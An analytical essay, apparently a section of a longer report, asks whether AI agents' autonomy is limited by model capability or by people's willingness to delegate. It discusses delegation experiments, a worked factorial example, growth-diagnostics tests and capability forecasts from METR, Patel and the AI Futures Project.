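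**Randomising the default.** No published field experiment seems to have randomised an agent's default permissions and measured how much it then did alone. The closest laboratory study is *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), in which an agent wrote messages for participants. Depending on the group, it needed approval for every message, only for messages that might contain sensitive information, or for none. Participants could not change the setting, so the study can show how imposed autonomy affects trust, but not whether the default or the user limited what the agent did alone. Showing that would require an experiment that lets people switch back from the default.

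Anthropic staggered its change of default in August 2026. It moved individual and team subscribers first, while large organisations and API users had to opt in for about another month. An analyst could compare the two groups over those weeks but, because the change was not random, would have to assume that their use would otherwise have followed the same trend. That assumption is doubtful because administrators in large organisations often fix the settings. The comparison would also apply only to people who had never chosen a default themselves.

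LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes a University of Chicago study of an earlier change at Cursor. The study found 39% more merged pull requests where Cursor's agent was the default. Merged code is a better outcome measure than code written, but it does not record how often somebody had to step in.

**Randomising information.** Telling users the agent's true record comes closest to the test with corrected beliefs. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) had 330 people judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds. In each round, participants could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems, some right 90% of the time and others very bad. A correct answer earned 30 coins.

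Labels showing each system's test accuracy did not change how much people delegated. Some bad systems also had good labels, but people still used the labels to choose better systems, and the labels raised their earnings when bad systems were not too common. A researcher who measured only the share of tasks delegated would have missed these effects.

In one group, nine of the ten systems were bad and the labels identified the good one with certainty. People in this group delegated more often than people without labels, but only 57.7% of the time. The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time, so their answers would earn 16.5 coins on average, compared with 27 for the good system's. Neither ability nor missing information explains why these people did 42% of the tasks themselves. They may have overrated their own judgement, doubted the labels or preferred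 to decide for themselves, and the experiment can't separate those reasons.

Information can also reveal uses that a firm had not thought of. *Mapping AI into Production* describes a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups, some of which received information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the rest. Both groups could use the same models, so capability was not the only limit. But the information was not a track record, so the gain need not have come from greater trust. Managers may have been willing to delegate a kind of work but never considered it.

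**Randomising the loss from failure.** Compensation changes *L* without changing the software. In the programmer's smaller job, where a success saves 30 minutes and a failure loses 270, a promise to compensate for 180 of the lost minutes lowers *t* from 0.9 to 90/120, or 0.75. A programmer with *b* = 0.8 would then delegate, while one with *b* = 0.6 would still refuse.

Varying the amount of compensation at random would reveal how reliable users believe the agent is. When checking takes no time, a user delegates once *b* is at least *L*/(30 + *L*). If a programmer refuses until compensation has cut the remaining loss to 120 minutes, their *b* is about 120/150, or 0.8. The firm could compare that with the agent's measured *r* to learn whether the programmer had been too cautious, without a questionnaire about trust. The calculation assumes that the programmer cares only about average minutes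 lost and that the offer itself does not raise *b*. An offer from the firm's own research department would be less likely to raise *b* than a guarantee from the developer, which users could reasonably take as a sign of confidence.

No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether an agent's errors could be undone or compensated. A field experiment that instead gave workers a reason to avoid relying on AI provides good evidence. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. An evaluator's scores helped decide who would be invited back at double pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

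Workers switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on it was private and in 26.2% when it was visible. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when reliance was visible. The AI and the information about it were the same for everyone, so the difference reflects willingness to use the AI, not its capability. This shows that willingness can limit use by itself and lower accuracy. However, the task involved one image at a time, with no agent carrying out a job, and the effect was about 4 points, so other limits could also matter.

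### Testing two factors together

An experiment that changes only one factor can miss the effect of changing both together. A firm could, for example, randomly give some staff a better model, some a report on their agent's true record, some both and some neither. The invented figures below give the share of tasks each group delegates.

| | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| **No information about the record** | 20% | 22% |
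| **Information about the record** | 35% | 60% |

The better model alone raises the share of tasks that staff delegate from 20% to 22%, and the information alone raises it to 35%. If the effects added up, staff with both would delegate 37% of their tasks. They delegate 60%, and the extra 23 points are the interaction. Even if the two effects multiplied, staff would delegate only 38.5% (20% × 1.1 × 1.75).

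In terms of tasks, the interaction is easy to understand. Out of every 100, staff delegate 20 anyway. About 15 need only the information, because the current agent is good enough and people don't know it. About 2 need only the better model. Some 23 need both, because the current agent isn't good enough for them and staff would not find out that the new one is. The other 40 stay with people whatever the firm does. (If a task or two would respond to either change alone, the number that need both rises to 24 or 25.)

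The better model adds 2 points on its own and 25 once staff have the information. If the firm had tried only the model, it would have decided that ability hardly mattered. Information is the limiting factor at first, and the model becomes one after that, so neither alone explains the 40-point gain.

The firm would need a fair number of people to see this. With 100 in each group, making one decision each, the interaction could plausibly be from about 5 to 41 points. With 400 in each group, the range narrows to about 14 to 32. The firm should also check whether the agent succeeded at the extra delegated tasks, because a report that led staff to hand over tasks the agent then failed would also raise delegation.

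### Short-run and long-run effects

The result of the same experiment can depend on when the firm measures delegation. Suppose staff who got the better model without the information learn about it by using it, and each month they close half the gap between their own delegation and the 60% of the group that had both. Their delegation rises from 22% to 41%, then to about 50% and 55%. The better model seems to add 2 points after a week and 35 after three months. Both figures are right, but the first measures the better model's effect before staff have learned about it, while the second includes the learning it caused.

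Cursor's records show a real delay of about this length. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi) covers developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, when two much stronger models came out. Messages per user rose by 44%. Developers first used the better models for more work of the same difficulty, and began to give them more complex tasks only after four to six weeks. Over the whole period, simple messages grew by 22% and complex ones by 68%, mostly in the last six weeks. The research team suggests that developers needed time to find out what the models could do and that firms needed time to reorganise.

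A two-week experiment would have missed most of that growth. But Cursor describes no comparison group, so some of the growth could be due to the season, product changes or people's increasing familiarity with agents in general.

In longer experiments, it is harder to keep the groups from influencing each other. A developer who trains on everyone's data also improves the control group's agent, which shrinks the measured difference. Freezing the model prevents this but keeps some customers on an old version. Colleagues in different groups may also tell each other about the better agent. Assigning whole teams to one condition limits this, but assigning 400 people as 20 teams gives much less precise results than assigning them individually.

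### Tests borrowed from growth diagnostics

Often nobody can run an experiment to isolate one factor. Economists who study poor countries have the same difficulty, since a government can't randomise its ports or courts, and almost everything in a poor country looks like an obstacle to growth. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposes using a decision tree to find the binding constraint, the one whose removal would help most. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to build a persuasive diagnosis.

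Their approach uses four signs to tell whether a constraint binds. If a lack of electricity is what holds a country back, firms should pay a lot for power, output should rise when supply improves, firms should buy their own generators, and the firms that prosper should be those that need little power. Each sign has a counterpart for AI agents.

Firms should pay much more for a slightly better model if capability is the limit, but should spend the money on audits, testing and insurance if trust is. Market prices can mislead because sellers set them for their own reasons. For example, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for auto mode's safety check when it changed the default, so the check's price no longer indicates how much users value avoiding permission prompts.

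Almog later asked some of the freelancers to rate one another, with their pay depending on the future accuracy of the worker they were matched with. They lowered a worker's rating slightly more for three extra uses of the AI's advice than for one wrong answer. Workers therefore had reason to expect a penalty for using the advice, and they gave up some accuracy to avoid it.

**Response to relaxing one factor.** The experiments above directly test whether the outcome changes when one factor is relaxed. Where no experiment exists, an analyst can trace the effect of a large improvement in one factor through to the final result. MIT Sloan describes research on more than 100,000 developers, whose coding activity was 40% higher with tools that complete code, 140% higher when they also used interactive agents and 180% higher when they added agents that work alone. The increase in finished products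 reaching users was much smaller, because the steps that people still do held up releases. The ability to write code had limited output, and once the tools improved it, review and release became the limit.

People's attempts to get around a limit can show that it constrains them. Many Claude Code users turned off permission prompts, and others avoided them by approving broad types of command in advance. Anthropic reports that 5% had rules allowing any shell command and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. This suggests that the prompts were limiting the agent's autonomy for these users.

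The 2025 survey of production agents found that teams building agents for customers mostly cap the number of steps and fix the sequence of tasks in advance, which works around unreliability. Splitting a job into small pieces, or running three agents on it and keeping the best result, also works around a lack of ability. Running the agent on a copy of the database is harder to classify, because it helps equally whether the agent is unreliable or the programmer wrongly distrusts it.

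If the consequences of errors limit autonomy, agents should do most of their independent work where mistakes do little harm or are easy to fix. If capability is the limit, they should do it where the work is easy for them, whatever the stakes. Programming can't distinguish these explanations, because models are good at it and automatic tests and version histories make mistakes easy to find and reverse. More useful cases are tasks that are easy but risky, such as paying routine invoices, or hard but harmless, such as drafting the plot of a novel that nobody has to publish.

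Differences between kinds of work may explain less than this test assumes. In a survey of software developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 53% gave agents high autonomy in testing and 51% in documentation, compared with 39% in security and compliance and 34% in planning. But autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. The type of activity and the level of autonomy each developer generally gave agents together left 70.3% of the variation unexplained. Part of that is measurement error, and part may be that developers differ in which tasks they trust an agent with. A comparison of whole industries would average out this variation, so the test works better when it compares the same developer across several tasks.

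## Forecasts that assume a single limit

Forecasters rarely have experiments to rely on. Most extend one trend, either in what agents can do or in how much people use them, and assume the other factor won't limit autonomy. Supporters of each single-limit view have given reasons for that assumption.

### Why ability might settle it

In December 2025 Patel argued that firms would adopt an agent as able as a human worker faster than they take on new employees. The agent could read a company's whole message history and all its files in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good job candidates from bad ones, whereas a firm that had vetted one AI worker could start as many copies as it wanted. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on such agents. Because firms were spending far less than that, Patel concluded that existing agents weren't good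 enough.

Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who was answering the claim that new technologies take a long time to integrate into the economy. Byrnes argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants integrate immediately, and that general AI will be able to do whatever they do. Immigrants don't need an industry to be redesigned before they arrive, because they find out what an employer needs, learn the local way of doing it and ask when something is unclear.

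Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. At a dinner, a biologist told him about having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because it isn't worth building one training pipeline for the way a laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task when a human assistant can learn both from a few corrections.

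This argument is persuasive about an agent that can learn as a person does. It is weaker about the agents firms had in 2025, because it infers low ability from low spending, which only works if delegation follows ability closely at every stage. A programmer who puts *b* at 0.8 for an agent with an *r* of 0.95 underuses a good agent. The comparison with immigrants also has limits. In most countries, even an excellent foreign-trained doctor has to pass local examinations or retrain before treating patients. Employers also learn little about one immigrant from another's mistakes, whereas copies of an agent share their flaws, which is a reason to delegate to them slowly at first.

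Tests on real work are better evidence for the capability view than spending figures are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, including the two that lead its index of capabilities, and that none met its standard for employees. Epoch AI was willing to hand over the tasks, so reluctance to delegate can't explain the result. An agent that falls short of that standard may still be worth using under supervision, however.

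### Why use might settle it

The best evidence for the opposite view comes from OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT Plus subscribers by how much reasoning the model did for them. Subscribers at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the median subscriber, and OpenAI's own staff averaged 15 times as much as the typical subscriber. The subscribers had the same models at the same price, so the models cannot account for the sevenfold gap. Even among people who used the business version every month, 19% had never tried its data analysis and 14% had never used its reasoning.

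OpenAI's explanations for the gap differ. Its chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, blamed the way workers use AI, according to Semafor's *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). Some give it tasks that are too small, such as looking things up, and others ask it to solve billion-dollar problems. The second group is willing to delegate but misjudges what the model can do. Simo put more weight on the product, and wanted ChatGPT to remember users' goals, connect to their other services and act without waiting for a request. On either account, use could grow a great deal without better models.

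The analyst Benedict Evans, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), argues that ChatGPT hasn't changed the lives of people who open it only once or twice a week and have no everyday use for it. He sees talk of a "capability gap" as a way to avoid admitting that the product has no clear fit with its market. The German technology site heise online similarly suggests in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that the 19% who never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. Heise also objects that people in some countries may use other companies' models, whose use OpenAI can't see, and that OpenAI's figures don't establish that more reasoning makes anyone more productive.

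Under the delegation rule, Evans's explanation means that the gain *G* is too small to make up for the time spent checking, so no agent would be reliable enough. But *G* could grow, because an agent that can take on a whole day's work gives people more to ask for. By May 2026, about a quarter of OpenAI's sampled Codex users had already asked for a day's work.

OpenAI's two definitions of the overhang also treat a person with few suitable tasks differently. Its January report compares what AI can do with how typical users use it, so this person adds to the overhang. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value people capture from it, so the same person may add nothing, because there was no more value to capture.

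### A position between the two

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes progress in AI methods, the building of useful products, and the spread of those products through organisations. Models can improve quickly, but people, firms and institutions change slowly. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades as well, which contradicts Patel's claim that capable agents would spread almost at once.

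They also disagree with OpenAI about low use. They think much of the caution is justified because models that do well on tests are often too unreliable for the job. Where mistakes are dangerous, as with self-driving cars, developers can only gather experience slowly, so limited use also holds back ability. Newsroom America reports that when METR added more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them.

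Narayanan and Kapoor's essay fits medicine better than it fits software. OpenAI's legal staff moved most of their AI work to Codex within a few months, and Cursor's users adapted to better models within weeks. But both groups were already at firms eager to use AI, and the essay's claim is about whole economies.

### What the forecasts predict

A forecast that extends METR's time horizon predicts ability on test tasks. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. By November, the leading models' time horizons had reached about a working week. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

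Such forecasts have recently been too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a prediction Cotra made in January, when the longest horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours and put the 80th percentile at around 40. Less than two months later, Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The November figure, a working week of 40 hours, was already at about Cotra's 80th percentile.

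Errors in the horizons matter less for forecasts than they seem to. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. At 3.6 months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts any predicted date by a little over four months. That shift is small for a forecast of several years, but a 2.3-fold error matters to a programmer deciding today whether to leave a ten-hour job unattended.

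Successive doublings of the horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so their recent doublings represent more progress than some of the early ones did.

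Delegation matters only when someone uses a horizon to predict how much work agents will do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on its own research, in which agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A 50% horizon of a working week would suggest a far better result on three-hour tasks. The agents also completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. Figures like these are the right starting point for estimating how much work agents will finish at a firm.

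The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts milestones that it defines by a company's preferences. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026).

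A larger revision came in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7 times (on a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2 to the power 0.8, or about 1.74). In August, even Kokotajlo's forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

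According to the update, everyone in the group now thinks a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The definition mentions a choice, but the forecast is about ability. A company at that point might still keep its human researchers, because humans and AI together could do better than either alone. The group's 35–65% chance of AI that "can automate all white-collar work" before 2028 is also about ability, since AI could be capable of this while most offices had automated very little.

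Patel's November forecast of expert-level AI in every field by 2030 is about ability too. Combined with his December argument that able agents spread quickly, it would imply widespread use soon after. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. That estimate is about use, because full automation requires people to hand over the work. The two forecasts need not conflict, since some of the decade between them could be time for adoption. But Erdil disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about ability, giving only about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

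### When one factor is enough

Suppose a firm has an agent that can work for four hours at the reliability the firm requires, and that this duration doubles every six months. The firm lets the agent run unattended for two hours at first and adds one hour each quarter.

| Months | Hours it can sustain | Hours permitted | Hours it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
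| 9 | 11.3 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 16 | 6 | 6 |

A forecaster who looks only at ability predicts 16-hour runs after a year, but the agent runs for six hours. A forecaster who extends the trend in actual runs gets the right answer, but only while the firm keeps raising its cap by an hour a quarter. If the firm removes the cap at the end of the year, runs jump to 16 hours and the forecast based on past runs is ten hours too low.

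The ability forecast would be sound if the firm always allowed more than the agent could sustain. If the agent started at one hour instead of four, it would reach four hours after a year, still under the cap of six, and the forecast would be exactly right. After 18 months, ability and permission would both be eight hours. After two years, the agent could sustain 16 hours but the firm would permit only ten, so the forecast would be wrong by six hours despite its perfect record in the first year. Permission therefore has to exceed ability for the whole period of the forecast, and past accuracy doesn't guarantee that.

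An ability forecast also works if permission is the limit but adjusts quickly. Suppose that each month the firm closes half of the remaining gap between what it permits and what the agent can sustain. If ability doubles every six months, permission settles at about 90% of ability, a little less than a month behind. If the firm closes only a twentieth of the gap each month, permission settles at about a third of ability, nearly ten months behind. Cursor's users took four to six weeks to give better models harder tasks, which is closer to the fast case. That delay hardly matters to a five-year forecast, but the evidence covers only people who already used agents and only one kind of work.

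A forecaster can also state the condition openly. The August update describes its forecasts as "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible", and the November one assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Both are legitimate, but readers who want to know what will happen have to estimate the chance that the condition holds. If someone put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at 70% without a slowdown, and the chance of a slowdown that would push it past 2027 at 40%, their overall figure would be 42%. The forecast may also affect whether the condition holds, because Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause or slow down. If companies did so because of the forecast, the milestone would not arrive on time, but the forecast could still have been right about what would happen without a slowdown.

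### AI companies and hospitals

AI companies' own research comes closest to meeting these conditions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often several at once. OpenAI believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Some researchers use as much as $23,000 worth of agent time in a day, according to Udinmwen, which few employers would pay for if they doubted the results. A failed experiment usually wastes only computing time and can be run again, so *L* is modest and *t* is fairly low.

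*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR as also finding no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) If so, reluctance to delegate was not seriously slowing research there, and a forecast based on ability is reasonable for running experiments and writing code.

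The assumption of a single limit is less secure for the rest of the job. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Models' limited ability explains part of this, since METR's staff found that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful. That is changing. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on this kind of design task, where models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. But people may want to keep the decision to pause or release a model, however capable models become. If staff who consider their companies' strongest models unsafe persuade those companies to hold the models back, permission will become the limit even in the laboratories.

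The conditions mostly don't hold in medicine. OpenAI's report describes Fleurique Franke, a Dutch general practitioner whose two clinics serve about 4,300 patients. She has ChatGPT draft replies to patients from national guidelines, then reviews and personalises them, and estimates that this saves a third of her time. If she spends most of the remaining time on review, a better model will help her only to the extent that it lets her review less.

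She has good reason to keep reviewing. Suppose an unreviewed reply saves five minutes and a serious mistake does harm equivalent to 10,000 minutes. Then *t* is 10,000/10,005, or about 0.9995, which allows one serious mistake in 2,000 replies. To be 95% confident of that rate from experience alone, she would have to see about 6,000 consecutive replies without a serious mistake, which is more than one for every patient in her clinics. She would also have to notice every mistake. Even an accurate forecast of models' clinical reasoning could therefore be a poor guide to when she will stop checking.

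Extending the trend in medical use is no more reliable. Regulators and insurers can suddenly change what they allow, as the firm in the example does when it removes its cap, and nobody can predict such a decision from a smooth curve of past use. Until someone has tested agents on many unreviewed cases, it is also unclear how far use would rise after the change. Franke's clinics could collect some of that evidence by comparing the drafts with the replies she sends.

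### Trends that already contain the other factor

A one-factor forecast is confused when the forecaster attributes a trend to either capability or willingness to delegate alone, though both produced it. Patel's December argument does this with revenue. He wrote that models were becoming more impressive as fast as optimists predicted but more useful only as fast as sceptics predicted. Firms' spending depends on both what the models can do and what firms are willing to delegate to them, so slow revenue growth could come from either.

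The AI Futures Project's forecast has a subtler form of the same problem. In August, Lifland and colleagues reasonably looked beyond time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon would correspond to a fully automated programmer. They added trends in AI companies' revenue and in "coding uplift", which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI. In the simple version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today, assumes that the part above 1 doubles every five months, and expects full automation when uplift reaches 20. The part above 1 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives May 2028.

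Uplift depends on how much engineers delegate. If delegated work took none of their time, an engineer who handed over a share *d* of the job would work 1/(1 − *d*) times as fast. Handing over 20% gives an uplift of 1.25, and handing over 75% gives 4. Anthropic's staff reported those figures in surveys seven months apart, so in principle the whole rise could have come from staff learning to delegate to an unchanged model. If that model could do 80% of the work, uplift could not exceed 5, and an uplift of 20 would require a model that could do 95%.

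That extreme case is certainly false, because the models improved a lot over those months. Anthropic's engineers are also about as keen to delegate as anyone, so their uplift probably follows ability fairly closely. Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be, because uplift and revenue both rise when people delegate more. The same applies to a method in the November update, which extrapolates the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation and gives a date of late 2027.

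Critics of these forecasts can make the reverse mistake of judging an agent's ability from its results on delegated work. Naam argues that real work shows much slower progress than the extrapolated horizons. One such extrapolation reached 26.7 hours at 80% success by September 2026, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, making the internal figure about 12 minutes. This gap is strong evidence against reading benchmark horizons as a forecast of finished work, but weaker evidence that ability is growing slowly, because the internal figure depends on which tasks staff choose to hand over. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If people delegate messier three-hour tasks as they come to trust an agent, its success rate on three-hour tasks can stay flat while the agent improves.

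Trends that combine capability and willingness to delegate are still useful for predicting the same combination. Past revenue is a sensible guide to next year's revenue, and past uplift at Anthropic to next year's uplift there, as long as neither factor stops growing. These trends can mislead a forecaster who uses them to predict when models will gain an ability, or who applies them to a different setting, such as a hospital. Nobody has fully separated the reasons the longest turns in Claude Code have lengthened, so a forecaster who extends that curve can predict longer turns but can't tell whether better models or more willing users will cause them.
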